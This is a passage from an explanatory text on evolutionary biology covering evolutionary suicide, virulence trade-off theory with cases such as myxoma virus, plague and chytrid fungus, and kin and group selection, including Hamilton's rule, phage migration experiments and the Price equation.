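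The species survives because an ordinary tumour cannot leave the body in which it arose. Each new cancer has to evolve from the beginning, while animals that resist cancer long enough to breed can pass that resistance on. A few cancers spread between animals, including a venereal tumour in dogs and a facial tumour in Tasmanian devils. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (2025) compares these tumours to the parasitic Cape bee. In both cases, a lineage can evade its host's defences partly because the two are closely related.

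Sex-ratio distorters threaten populations more directly. In many animals, a male passes his Y chromosome to his sons and his X chromosome to his daughters. If a mutant Y disables the sperm that carry an X, and the remaining sperm fertilise as many eggs as usual, all of the male's offspring are sons with the mutant Y. He therefore passes on twice as many Y chromosomes as an ordinary male.

If the mutant Y starts in 1% of males and they mate as successfully as others, the ratio of mutant to ordinary males doubles every generation. After seven generations, about 56% of males carry the mutant. After ten, about 91% do, and about 4% of the offspring that generation produces are daughters. If each female leaves four surviving offspring, the number of females starts to fall once more than half the males carry the mutant. The mutant Y keeps spreading however few females remain, because it leaves more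 copies than the ordinary Y in every generation. Unless something stops it, its spread leads to evolutionary suicide.

The other chromosomes do not share the mutant Y's advantage. They pass through both sons and daughters, and when females are scarce, the average daughter leaves more offspring than the average son. A gene on one of these chromosomes that disables the mutant Y spreads because it restores the production of daughters. Rankin and colleagues list the conflict between sex chromosomes among those that other genes have suppressed. Suppression works only if a suitable mutation appears before the females run out.

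### The species that are left

The faster self-destructive species die out, the more biased a sample today's species are. In a hypothetical example, equal numbers of self-destructive and restrained species arise, but the self-destructive ones last 10,000 years on average and the restrained ones a million. Half of all the species that ever arose would then be self-destructive, but only about 1% of those alive at any one time would be. The short-lived species would also be less likely to leave fossils.

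This bias means that a lack of living examples is weak evidence that evolutionary suicide is rare. The bias does not show that suicide is common, since living examples would also be lacking if self-destructive species almost never arose.

Differences in survival among species can also act as a form of selection. Rankin and colleagues suggest that this selection would favour species in which selfish mutants are unlikely to succeed. In social amoebas, for instance, some mutations that let cells cheat also prevent them from forming spores. Species with this kind of genetic link may have outlasted species without it, although the link could also be a by-product of how the genes work.

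This selection can also act when internal conflict only makes a species less productive, because a competing species may then replace it. Rankin and colleagues therefore expect species with severe internal conflicts to disappear more often, even where they could have survived alone.

One objection is that selection among species is slow, because individuals reproduce and die far faster than species arise and go extinct. Chance can also determine which species survive, since a group of related species often has only a few members. Jablonski replies that selection among species can still affect how many species have wings, even if it may be too slow to build something as complex as a wing. Similarly, it can make species with selfish mutants less common, even though it cannot stop such a mutant from spreading through a population.

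Evolutionary trees offer a partial test of whether evolutionary suicide happens in nature. If a trait regularly destroys the species that evolve it, it should appear in many scattered, recently formed species but seldom in large, old groups. This pattern would show that lineages with the trait do not last, but not whether they destroyed themselves or were only less able to survive changes in their surroundings.

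## When does selection stop parasites from destroying their hosts?

Selection limits the harm a parasite does when the parasite loses more transmission by killing a host early than it gains by exploiting the host faster. A parasite under this limit may still kill half the hosts it infects, and the limit weakens when several strains share a host. It does little to protect a host species that the parasite can survive without. The chytrid fungus, for example, infects many amphibian species and has probably helped to wipe out dozens of them while persisting on others.

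### The trade-off between spreading and killing

A harsh strain of parasite replaces milder ones if it causes more new infections, even though mild strains may be better for parasites in general. For much of the twentieth century, biologists instead expected parasites to become harmless, because a parasite that destroys its hosts destroys its own food supply. Anderson and May (1982) complained in *Coevolution of hosts and parasites* that most textbooks stated this without support. The expectation has the same flaw as the idea that predators spare prey for the good of their species.

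Trade-off theory, which Anderson and May helped to found, therefore compares strains by the number of new infections that one infected host causes. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, give the standard formula for this reproduction number:

R₀ = βS/(μ + α + γ)

Here S is the number of uninfected hosts, and β is the rate at which an infected host infects each of them. An infection ends when the host dies of other causes (at rate μ), dies of the infection (at rate α, the parasite's virulence) or recovers (at rate γ), so the average infection lasts 1/(μ + α + γ).

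The theory assumes that a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host both transmits more and does more damage. Without this link, the best value of α for the parasite would be zero. Suppose that β rises with the square root of α. A 1% rise in α then raises transmission by about 0.5%, but it also shortens the infection by 1% multiplied by α's share of the total μ + α + γ. These effects balance when α is half of that total, so the best virulence for the parasite is α = μ + γ.

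In an invented example, μ + γ is 0.1 a day, and a strain with a virulence of 0.1 infects one host a day when all 1,000 hosts are uninfected:

| Virulence, α (per day) | New infections per day | Average duration (days) | New infections in total, R₀ | Infected hosts killed by the parasite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 80% |
| 1.6 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 94% |

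The strain at 0.4 spreads only 80% as well as the strain at 0.1, because it transmits twice as fast but for less than half as long. The strain at 0.025 also spreads only 80% as well, because it transmits too slowly to make up for its hosts living longer.

This restraint benefits the parasite and can be bad for the hosts. The winning strain kills half of the hosts it infects, although a milder strain could also persist. The winning strain also leaves the fewest hosts uninfected. The number of infections holds steady when each one causes one more. The winning strain, at 0.1, reaches that point after reducing the uninfected hosts from 1,000 to 200, while the strain at 0.4 would reach it at 250. With only 200 uninfected hosts, each infection with the harsher strain causes 0.8 new ones, so that strain dies out.

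In the predator model, selection kept raising the attack rate because a predator lost nothing by catching more prey. A parasite lives inside its food supply, so a strain that kills its host early loses the transmission that host would still have provided. The strain bears this loss alone, whereas all the parasites in the area share the harm from a shrinking host population. Rankin and colleagues point out that if restraint benefits the individual directly, there is no tragedy of the commons to resolve.

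The result depends on the shape of the trade-off between virulence and transmission. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* explains that intermediate virulence evolves if each further rise in virulence adds less transmission than the last. If each rise adds more, selection favours the highest virulence possible. In the example, if β rises with α to the power 0.9 instead of 0.5, the best virulence is 0.9 a day, nine times as high. If β is proportional to α, selection always favours more virulent strains.

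### When faster killing pays

The formula α = μ + γ predicts that virulence should rise when hosts die more often from other causes. If a host will soon die anyway, the parasite gains little by keeping it alive. Cressler and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers transferred parasites from host to host and varied how long the hosts lived. Parasites whose hosts died early evolved to be more virulent. In another experiment, replacing 80% of the hosts had the opposite effect. A later explanation was that heavy mortality left fewer strains competing within each host.

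Virulence should also be higher early in an epidemic. With 1,000 uninfected hosts, infections with the strain of virulence 0.1 grow at a rate of 0.8 a day, and those with the strain of virulence 0.4 grow at 1.5. The harsher strain spreads faster while more than 300 hosts are uninfected, because a short infection matters less when new hosts are easy to reach. Once the milder strain has reduced the uninfected hosts to 200, infections with the harsher strain decline at a rate of about 0.1 a day.

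Berngruber and colleagues tested this prediction with two strains of the bacteriophage λ, which can either burst a bacterium and infect others or insert itself into the bacterium's genome and be copied when the bacterium divides. One strain mostly burst its hosts, and the other mostly stayed inside them. The strain that burst its hosts dominated early in the epidemic, and the milder one took over as infections became common. According to Cressler and colleagues, a mathematical model had predicted the direction and size of these changes.

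### Strains that share a host

When two strains infect the same host, a restrained strain keeps the host alive for its rival as well. The cost of killing the host is no longer private, and the host becomes a commons. Suppose that each strain in the example transmits as fast as it would alone, and that the host's death rate from infection is the average of the two strains' virulences. The total number of new infections each strain causes is then:

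| | Rival at 0.1 | Rival at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strain at 0.1 | 5 | 2.9 |
| Strain at 0.4 | 5.7 | 4 |

When two strains share a host, a harsh strain does better than a mild one whether its rival is harsh or mild, but two harsh strains each cause fewer infections than two mild ones. Within-host competition is therefore a component tragedy for the parasites, because they transmit less in total, and it makes the disease deadlier for the hosts. If the strains are close relatives, exploiting the host less again helps copies of the same genes, and models predict lower virulence.

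The best-known experiments used *Plasmodium chabaudi*, a malaria parasite that infects rodents. In *Virulence and competitive ability in genetically diverse malaria infections* (2005), de Roode and colleagues examined strains that competed in the same host and then passed to mosquitoes. The more virulent strains, which destroyed more red blood cells, tended to dominate. The mix of strains in the mosquitoes closely matched the mix in the blood, so strains that did better in the host were also transmitted more. Bell, de Roode and colleagues (2006), in *Within-host competition in genetically diverse malaria infections*, confirmed that the more virulent a strain was relative to its rival, the less it suffered from competition. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* reports that the pattern holds across mice with different genes and levels of immunity.

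More virulent strains do not outcompete less virulent ones in every malaria parasite. *Within-host Competition Does Not Select for Virulence in Malaria Parasites* describes mixed-strain infections of a related species, *Plasmodium yoelii*, in which a harmless strain eventually excluded one of intermediate virulence. The paper suggests that the strain that dominates during the first week provokes a stronger immune response against itself, which later allows its rival to take over. The mice could still infect mosquitoes at that later stage, so the strain that dominated early did not necessarily transmit the most.

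Parasites can evolve higher virulence without greatly reducing the number of hosts. *Revisiting implementation of multiple natural enemies in pest management* (Alharbi, Sandhu and colleagues, 2022) modelled a pest that several parasite species could infect at once. Adding parasite species made each one evolve higher virulence but often barely reduced the number of pests, and adding too many could make pest control worse. In some simulations, one or more of the parasite species evolved to extinction while the pest survived.

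### Myxoma virus in rabbits

The most famous record of changing virulence comes from Australia, where the authorities released myxoma virus in 1950 to control European rabbits. According to Alharbi and colleagues, the virus killed 99.8% of infected rabbits at first, but it later killed a smaller share and rabbits remained numerous.

Frank Fenner and other virologists tracked changes in the virus's deadliness by infecting laboratory rabbits with field samples. Because laboratory rabbits had no history of exposure, any change in their death rate had to come from the virus. Within a few years, the most common strains killed roughly 70% to 95% of these rabbits. Milder strains existed but did not take over, which contradicts the old view that parasites evolve to become harmless.

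*Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* describes how researchers have explained the intermediate level of virulence. They first proposed that virulence trades off against recovery, with rabbits clearing the mildest strains quickly and so having less time to pass them on. Later researchers fit the data better by adding a link between virulence and transmission rate.

Wild rabbits also evolved to be much more likely to survive a given strain, so the fall in field deaths overstates how much milder the virus became. Virulence then rose again. By the 1990s, some field strains killed laboratory rabbits very quickly, in some cases through a collapse resembling septic shock.

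Trade-off theory can account for this rise. If resistance slows the virus's growth, a strain that was once too deadly now leaves its host alive for longer, and a mild strain may hardly transmit at all. If resistant rabbits also recover sooner, γ rises and so does the best virulence. A strain can therefore be lethal to laboratory rabbits but only moderately lethal to the wild ones in which it evolved. However, this explanation came after the rise was observed, and the virus and the rabbits changed together, so their effects are hard to separate. Strains in Scotland also remained more virulent than those in Australia in the years after the virus's release (Kain 2018), so the same virus need not settle at the same virulence everywhere.

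### Plague bacteria

*Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague, is a more recent case. It normally carries many copies of the gene *pla*, which helps it reach the lymph nodes and multiply there. *Yersinia pestis strains from Latvia show depletion of the pla virulence gene* (Susat, Bonczarowska and colleagues, 2020) reported fewer copies in bacteria from people buried in Riga in the seventeenth century, late in the pandemic that began with the Black Death. *Attenuation of virulence in Yersinia pestis across three plague pandemics* (Sidhu, Mas Fiol and colleagues, 2025) found the same loss in the earlier pandemic that began in the sixth century. In both pandemics, the loss appeared about a century after the start.

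Researchers can't tell from ancient DNA how deadly a strain was, so they tested mice with three modern strains from Vietnam that had the same loss of *pla*. The strains came from the collection at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. In bubonic plague, the loss reduced mortality from 100% to 85%, and the mice that died lived about two days longer. It made no difference in the forms that infect the lungs or the blood directly.

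Sidhu and colleagues suggest that the early waves of plague killed so many rats that the survivors lived in scattered groups. An infected rat that lived two days longer would have been more likely to carry the infection to the next group, so milder strains would have had the advantage. This resembles the later stage of an epidemic in the example, when uninfected hosts are hard to reach.

The mouse experiments support the claim that losing the gene reduced virulence, but they did not measure whether infected rats spread the milder strains further. The number of rats in medieval cities is also uncertain. The gene was lost in separate pandemics, which suggests selection, but it may just be easy to lose, since the researchers identified a mechanism that probably deletes it repeatedly.

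The milder ancient strains did not last. Progress Educational Trust's *A single gene shaped the course of the Black Death pandemic* reports that they probably died out while the ordinary type continued to circulate in wild rats outside the cities. Institut Pasteur's *The plague bacillus became less virulent* (2025) reports that most strains circulating today are highly virulent. If the hypothesis is right, selection favoured milder bacteria in city rats for a time, but plague as a whole did not become mild.

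### Criticisms of the trade-off theory

Critics object that the theory depends on a link between traits that it assumes without establishing. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* points out that if transmission, recovery and host death could evolve separately, selection would favor a virus that transmits more, lasts longer and kills no one. Models prevent this by assuming that some of these traits are linked. Cressler and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have demonstrated such links surprisingly rarely, and a survey of plant parasites spread by insects and other carriers found little sign of them.

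Defenders of the theory reply that the experiments are difficult and that many have measured the wrong things. The theory concerns the rate at which infected hosts die, but experimenters often record weight loss, anaemia or the percentage of patients who die. That percentage can fall even when the death rate rises. If natural deaths are ignored, a strain with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1 kills half of its hosts, while one with α = 0.15 and γ = 0.3 kills hosts at a faster rate but kills only a third of them.

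Cressler and colleagues also argue for testing the theory's predictions, not only its assumptions. If virulence changes as predicted when researchers alter the hosts' lifespan or the route of transmission, the trade-off may exist even though nobody has measured it directly. This reply is reasonable, but the evidence varies by prediction. It is strong for the prediction that transmission from parent to offspring favours milder parasites, and mixed for predictions about insect-borne parasites.

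Another objection is that host death may be too rare to matter. Suppose people recover from an infection at a rate of 0.2 a day and die of it at a rate of 0.001 a day. Doubling the death rate then shortens the average infection by only about 0.5%, which even a small gain in transmission would outweigh. *Death is overrated* considers whether detection could harm the parasite more than host death does, for instance because people avoid or isolate those who are visibly ill. There would still be a trade-off, but the level of virulence that selection favours would depend on how others react to the sick.

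The theory also applies poorly to new diseases. Ebert and Bull (2008) distinguish established diseases, such as malaria and leprosy, from those that have recently entered a host and may still be adapting to it, such as HIV, which entered humans only in the twentieth century. The harm a parasite does in a new host may be an accident of its biology rather than a level favoured by selection. Even for established diseases, selection often does not maximise R₀ in models that include multiple infections, scattered hosts or more than one route of transmission.

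These criticisms mostly concern how well the theory predicts a particular level of virulence. They leave intact its basic argument that early host death can limit virulence if it reduces a strain's transmission, but the size of that reduction has to be measured for each disease.

### How a parasite can eliminate its host

Even without limits on virulence, a parasite that kills every host it infects may fail to wipe out the host population, because infections become rarer as hosts become scarce. In the example, the parasite declines whenever fewer than 200 uninfected hosts remain, and the host population can recover. For this reason, Alharbi and colleagues note that a specialist parasite can rarely eradicate a pest by itself unless the pest has a strong Allee effect. A specialist parasite that does eradicate its host dies out too.

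This protection disappears if each infected host meets as many others in a sparse population as in a dense one, which Boldin and Kisdi's gradual route to extinction assumes. Suppose an infected host in the example would still cause one new infection a day if everyone it met were uninfected. The parasite then spreads whenever more than 20% of the hosts are uninfected, whether there are 1,000 of them or 50. If infections kill hosts faster than the hosts reproduce, the population can die out.

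A parasite can also wipe out one host species while another host keeps the parasite going. Biologists call a species or place that sustains a parasite a reservoir. In an invented example, a common frog tolerates a fungus and sheds its spores into a pond where a rare frog also lives. Without the disease, the rare frog population would grow at a rate of 0.3 a year. The spores infect the rare frogs at a rate of 0.5 per frog per year, and 90% of infections are fatal, which adds 0.45 to the annual death rate. The rare population therefore shrinks at a rate of 0.15 a year and falls from 1,000 frogs to one in about 46 years.

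The common frogs keep each rare frog's risk of infection the same however few rare frogs are left. If the rare frogs were the fungus's only hosts, infections would fall as the frogs died, and the decline could stop. A fungal strain that spared the rare species would gain almost nothing, because nearly all of its spores come from the common one.

### The fungus that kills amphibians

Chytridiomycosis is a skin disease of amphibians caused by two species of chytrid fungus. One of them, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, causes nearly all the known damage. It probably originated in Asia and spread with human help, including through the wildlife trade. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, estimated that the disease had contributed to declines in at least 501 species. They classed 90 of these as confirmed or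 presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had declined by more than 90%.

Scheele and colleagues attribute the damage to features that weaken the feedback from host deaths. The fungus infects many species, spreads easily between them, and persists in reservoir hosts and in the environment. It has also remained highly virulent. Of 292 surviving species with known population trends, 60 showed early signs of recovery, mostly small increases in single populations. The amphibians may have evolved resistance in some of these cases, so recovery does not necessarily mean that the fungus became milder.

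Lambert and colleagues (2020) challenged how the estimate linked the disease to each species' decline. The original study had graded the evidence for each species, with expert opinion alone as the lowest grade and surveys from before and after a decline as the highest. When Lambert and colleagues tried to reproduce the grades from the published data, more than half of the species changed grade, and many dropped to expert opinion alone. Of the 23 species with the highest grade, over three quarters had cited references that did not clearly support it. Lambert and colleagues did not dispute that chytridiomycosis had harmed amphibians, but they considered it unresolved how many species were affected and which ones.

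Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) defended the figures in *Response to Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”*. They said that the columns Lambert and colleagues had relied on contained only part of the evidence, and that their own grades also drew on 454 references and the judgement of specialists. Many declines happened before the fungus was described in 1998, so the original reports could not have named it. For instance, a 1989 study of Australia's corroboree frogs noted a drought, and later research established the role of the disease. They also pointed out that the stricter method cast doubt on some of the best-documented declines.

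The reply explains why an old report may not mention the fungus, but outsiders still cannot check each expert judgement. The figure of 90 species is therefore an informed estimate, and some of them may have died out for other reasons or may survive undetected. The case for the importance of reservoirs rests on examples in which the fungus persists in one host while destroying another, not on the exact number. In one such example, a more common frog carries the fungus and increases the rare corroboree frog's exposure to it.

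The fungus need not have evolved greater virulence to cause this damage. Trade brought it to amphibians that had little resistance, and their deaths did the fungus little harm wherever it had other hosts. The extinctions are therefore not evolutionary suicide by either the fungus or the amphibians.

### Dependence on the victim

Feedback protects a victim only if the exploiter depends on that victim. Specialist and generalist predators differed for this reason in the model of cautious prey. The same rule helps explain how plague could kill an estimated 30% to 50% of Europe's people between 1347 and 1352. Popular Science's *How the bubonic plague has survived for centuries* describes black rats in cities as the hosts that multiplied the infection. If the bacterium depended mainly on rats, a strain that killed fewer people would have gained little.

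A parasite's dependence on its host can differ even within one host species. Marek's disease virus, which infects chickens, has become more virulent since farmers began vaccinating against it around 1970. The vaccines keep birds alive but do not stop them from catching or spreading the virus. Cressler and colleagues cite evidence that vaccinated chickens can sustain strains so deadly that they would die out among unvaccinated ones. Unvaccinated birds nearby then face a more dangerous virus. Experiments show that vaccinated birds spread the deadliest strains, though other changes in poultry farming may also have favoured virulence.

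Parasites that survive outside a host might also be expected to kill more freely, because they depend less on a living host. A comparison of 16 human respiratory parasites fits this idea: smallpox and tuberculosis, which are often deadly, survive much longer in the environment than the viruses that cause colds. But a comparison of 16 bacteriophages found the reverse, perhaps because the traits that help a virus multiply can make it less durable.

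Parasites that pass from parent to offspring need their host to survive and breed, so much of the harm they do to it reduces their own transmission. Among nematode worms that live on fig wasps, species with more opportunity to spread between unrelated wasps do more harm to their hosts' reproduction. In experiments that changed how other parasites were transmitted, the parasites became milder with more transmission from parent to offspring and harsher with more transmission between unrelated hosts.

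A parasite that depends completely on its host may still wipe out a small host population, because the feedback takes time to act. If a virus as deadly as the first myxoma strain infected every rabbit in a population of 10,000, about 20 would survive. In a population of 100, there would be about an 82% chance that none survived.

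## When do kinship and group structure favour restraint?

Kinship and group structure favour restraint when the food an individual spares goes mainly to others that inherit the same restraint, and when the extra offspring this food supports can settle away from their relatives. If those offspring stay and crowd out relatives, much or all of the benefit disappears. Experiments on viruses and bacteria mostly fit this account, although the researchers usually controlled how the groups formed, mixed and died out.

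### A tug-of-war within a group

Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, describes the conflict with a model in which group members compete for shares of what the group produces. An individual puts a fraction x of its effort into competing with the rest of its group, and the average member puts in y. The individual's fitness is:

w = (x/y)(1 − y)

The first term is its share relative to the average member's. The second is the group's output as a fraction of the maximum. Competition reduces this fraction because effort spent competing produces nothing.

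In an invented example, each group has ten unrelated members, all with a selfishness of 0.5. Each group produces half of what it could, and each member has a fitness of 0.5. A mutant with a selfishness of 0.6 raises its group's average to 0.51. Its own fitness rises to about 0.58, while each neighbour's falls to 0.48 and the group's total falls from 5 to 4.9. The mutant spreads, and further mutants push selfishness higher until it reaches 0.9. Residents then have a fitness of 0.1, and mutants at 0.8 or 1 both do slightly worse.

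To find the stopping point in general, let r be the slope of y against x, or how much the group's average rises when an individual's own selfishness rises. A small increase in x then changes fitness by ∂w/∂x + r(∂w/∂y). If everyone's selfishness is z, the first derivative is (1 − z)/z and the second is −1/z. The two effects balance when (1 − z)/z = r/z, which gives:

z = 1 − r

The group's output, 1 − z, therefore equals r.

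Here r is an individual's average relatedness to all members of the group, including itself. In a group of N members, r = 1/N + (N − 1)ρ/N, where ρ is the relatedness between different members. If the members are unrelated, ρ = 0 and r = 1/N.

| Group | Relatedness to whole group, r | Stable selfishness | Output kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strangers | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 10 strangers | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
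| 10 full siblings | 0.55 | 0.45 | 55% |
| A clone of any size | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The model compares types without tracking population size, but such losses could drive a population extinct. Suppose each individual would leave five offspring if nobody competed. Among ten siblings it leaves 2.75, but among ten strangers it leaves 0.5, and the population dies out. If groups shrink as the population declines, r rises and the decline may stop, as in Parvinen's model of contributions to a common pool.

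### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. *The path to re-evolve cooperation is constrained in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* gives the condition, known as Hamilton's rule, as:

rB > C

Here C is the cost to the individual that helps, B is the benefit to the recipient, and r is the relatedness between the two. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that a relative can raise three more. If the relative is a full sibling, rB is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so helping spreads. If it is a half-sibling, rB is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the cost, so helping disappears.

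The tug-of-war model follows the same rule for small changes in behaviour. At a selfishness of z, an individual that competes slightly less loses part of its share, at a proportional rate of 1/z. A reduction in the group's average selfishness offsets that loss and also raises output, giving each member a benefit of 1/z + 1/(1 − z). At z = 0.9, the cost is about 1.1 and the benefit about 11.1, so the cost equals r times the benefit when r is 0.1.

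Family ties are the most familiar source of relatedness, but Frank points out that the argument requires only that the behaviour of interacting individuals be correlated and at least partly heritable. In his example, a group contains several species of microbe. If competitive strains of one species tend to live with competitive strains of another, they gain little over their neighbours and share an inefficient group. Restrained strains that live together do better, even though they share no recent ancestor.

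### Kin selection and group selection

In terms of group selection, whether restraint or selfishness evolves depends on how much of the variation in selfishness lies between groups, which favours restraint, and how much lies within them, which favours selfishness.

Suppose that half of a population is greedy and half is restrained, and that individuals pair up at random. About a quarter of the pairs are entirely greedy, a quarter are entirely restrained and half are mixed. Exactly half of the variance in greed lies between pairs. This fraction equals the relatedness r, which is 1/N for groups of N strangers and so 1/2 for pairs. If every pair consisted of clones, all of the variance would lie between pairs, and r would be 1. In this model, high relatedness and large differences between groups are therefore the same condition.

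Kramer and Meunier (2016) report in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* that biologists have argued about the theories of kin selection and multilevel selection for almost half a century. Multilevel selection theories consider selection both within and among groups.

Part of the disagreement is over whether groups become adapted. Wilson and Wilson (2007) propose multilevel selection as the foundation for the study of social behaviour. They begin with Darwin's observation that high moral standards give a person little or no advantage within a tribe but give the tribe an immense advantage over others. Wild, Gardner and West (2009), in *Adaptation and the evolution of parasite virulence in a connected world*, accept that selection can act among groups but deny that this makes the group an adapted unit. They expect individuals to behave as if maximising their inclusive fitness,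 which counts their effects on relatives' reproduction as well as their own. Groups should maximise their own success only in extreme cases where the members have no conflict of interest. In the tug-of-war model, that means r = 1. Ten siblings still waste 45% of their output in that model, even though selection among groups has restrained them.

Biologists also dispute whether standard calculation methods always give the same result. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) derives a condition for altruism to spread when rare. The condition matches Hamilton's rule when benefits simply add up, but differs when they don't, for instance when two helpers achieve more than twice as much as one. The paper reports that a widely used kin-selection method gives wrong answers in some realistic situations. Wild and colleagues hold that the two approaches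 never conflict if biologists do the analysis correctly.

Frank treats the group description as a useful shorthand that works best when groups have clear boundaries. It is harder to use if, for example, some members benefit from restraint but never compete, because one must then track how much each kind of member contributes to future generations. These disagreements do not change the result for simple groups like those in the table.

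### Competition among relatives

Offspring that stay near their birthplace live among relatives, but this is not always enough to favour restraint. In 1992, the theorist Peter Taylor showed that competition among those relatives can exactly cancel the benefit of restraint.

In Taylor's model, each patch of habitat has room for a fixed number of adults, and offspring either stay or move to a random patch. Less movement makes neighbours more closely related, but it also makes the extra offspring produced by helping more likely to displace the offspring of the helper's relatives. These two effects cancel out at every rate of movement, so helping spreads only if it would also spread in a well-mixed population.

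Suppose a patch has room for ten adults and no offspring leave it. Greedy adults raise 20 young between them, while restrained adults waste less food and raise 40. Either way, only ten young find places. A restrained individual among greedier neighbours therefore gives up part of its share without increasing the number of relatives that survive. Frank concludes more generally that if the amount a group can produce is fixed, selection increases competition regardless of relatedness.

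Crowding among relatives can instead favour leaving. In another of Frank's models, a fraction c of the offspring that leave die on the way, and selection favours sending out a fraction (r − c)/(r − c²). When one mother's offspring fill a patch, r is 1. Even if half of those that leave die, she does best by sending out two thirds of her young, because the survivors compete with strangers, whereas at home they would compete mostly with their siblings.

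The stable level of selfishness also depends on the scale at which individuals share the resource. In the original tug-of-war, a greedy individual takes from its own group. Frank also considers the case where it takes from the whole population while still lowering its own group's output. Stable selfishness then rises from 1 − r to 1/(1 + r), so even clones, which would not compete at all in the original model, put half of their effort into taking from other groups.

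Restraint is most likely when relatives share a resource locally and their surplus offspring compete for new sites over a wide area. The mice in Maynard Smith's haystack model, which scattered after breeding, had this kind of life cycle. But groups can compete mainly with their neighbours. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue in *The cancellation effect at the group level* that this hinders cooperation, because a cooperative group then tends to face other cooperative groups, which are harder to outcompete.

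Taylor's result has exceptions. If a patch can support more adults when its members use food efficiently, restraint increases the number of places as well as the number of young. Benefits can also build up over time. Frank (2010), in *Demography and the tragedy of the commons*, points out that cooperation early in a colony's growth may make the colony larger and more likely to survive for many generations. Those later gains can greatly increase the amount of cooperation that selection favours.

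### Viruses with near and distant hosts

In 2006, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested the effect of migration using the bacteriophage T4 and its host, *Escherichia coli*. They grew the two in many small wells, regularly transferred part of each culture to fresh medium, and moved some bacteria and phages between wells. Migrants came only from neighbouring wells in one treatment and could come from any well in the other.

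Prudent phages dominated when migration was local, and rapacious ones evolved when it was unrestricted. Rapacious phages displaced prudent ones in shared wells, but prudent phages produced more offspring when they had a well to themselves. Local migration mostly sent rapacious phages to nearby wells, where their relatives had often already killed the bacteria. Unrestricted migration kept bringing them to wells full of bacteria or prudent phages. Similarly, greedy lineages in the grid models of predators ran out of nearby prey.

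A later study of the same system, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, traced rapacity to mutations in a single gene, *rI*. These mutations made the phage more virulent and were enough to explain why better competitors were less productive. They were more common under unrestricted migration. The selfish phages therefore arose by mutation during the experiment, unlike the cheaters that researchers added to cultures of *Myxococcus* and yeast.

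Michael Boots and Michael Mealor found a similar effect in an insect virus in 2007. They kept moth larvae in edible jelly, which was soft in some populations and hard in others (Yong, 2008, *Viruses evolve to be more infectious in well-connected populations*). The larvae moved widely through soft jelly, but in hard jelly they kept meeting the same neighbours. After 40 weeks, or eight generations, viruses from the hard jelly were about a third as infective as those from the soft jelly. Boots and Mealor measured how readily the virus infected larvae, which is different from how much it harmed each one.

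Some biologists took the phage and moth results as evidence for Wynne-Edwards's idea that animals restrain themselves for the good of the group. Wild and colleagues responded with a model of parasites in patches that each hold a few hosts. They identified three reasons why restricted movement favours milder parasites:

- Parasite offspring that stay are worth less than those that leave, since they cannot reach patches with fewer parasites.
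- A parasite that infects more of its neighbours leaves fewer uninfected hosts for itself.
- It also leaves fewer for its relatives.

Killing a host can also have the opposite effect, by removing a competitor and making room for a new, uninfected host. In the model, this benefit was too small to reverse the result. A parasite that ruins its patch harms both itself and its relatives there, so the explanation is compatible with selection among groups, although it does not require a group-level purpose.

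Restricted movement doesn't always make parasites slower to kill. In *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017) separated two effects of spatial structure, relatedness and the local supply of hosts. They put phages and *Pseudomonas fluorescens* bacteria in sets of 12 wells. Some wells started with one phage clone, which made relatedness high, and others with one fast-killing and one slow-killing clone. They pooled each set after 8 hours, while bacteria were still relatively plentiful, or after 24 hours, when they were scarcer. They then started new wells with randomly chosen phages, and repeated this for three transfers.

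When bacteria were scarce, phages that killed their hosts in about 28 minutes won against those that took about 31 minutes, whether or not relatedness was high. The slower phages won only when bacteria were plentiful and each well held a single clone. The fast-killing phages were worse at spreading to new hosts, so they may have used up a limited supply of bacteria more slowly. A parasite can therefore be restrained in how it spreads while quickly killing the hosts it infects. Which phages won depended partly on the strains available, since none combined slow killing with poor transmission.

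Evidence from outside such experiments is less direct. Simonet and McNally (2021), in *Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota*, compared bacterial species from the human gut and found that relatedness predicted how many genes for cooperation they carried. This fits Hamilton's rule across a wide range of bacteria, but a comparison of species cannot rule out that some other factor affects both relatedness and cooperation.

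### Cooperators that decline in every group

Cooperators can become more common overall while becoming rarer in every group. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, illustrate this with three groups that start at the same size:

| Cooperators at the start | Cooperators at the end | Growth of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 4.5-fold |
| 50% | 45% | 3-fold |
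| 25% | 20% | 1.5-fold |

Cooperators lose five percentage points in each group. But the most cooperative group grows the most, so it makes up half of the final population instead of a third. Cooperators therefore rise from 50% of the total to 53.3%.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 splits this change into two parts. If p is the share of cooperators in a group, Δp is its change within the group and w is the group's growth, then:

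(average w) × (overall change in cooperators' share) = cov(w, p) + average of wΔp

The covariance, which measures how strongly growth goes together with cooperation, is 0.25 here. Adding the −0.15 from losses within groups gives 0.10, and dividing that by the average growth of 3 gives an increase of 3.3 percentage points.

Chuang and colleagues reproduced the effect with engineered *E. coli*. As in the experiment by Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues, producers released a molecule that switched on antibiotic resistance, and non-producers used the molecule without making it. The researchers grew cultures that started with different shares of producers in the antibiotic chloramphenicol for 12 to 13 hours. The producers' share did not rise in any mixed culture, but cultures with more producers grew much larger. When the researchers pooled ten mixed cultures, the producers' overall share had risen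 by about 10 percentage points on average.

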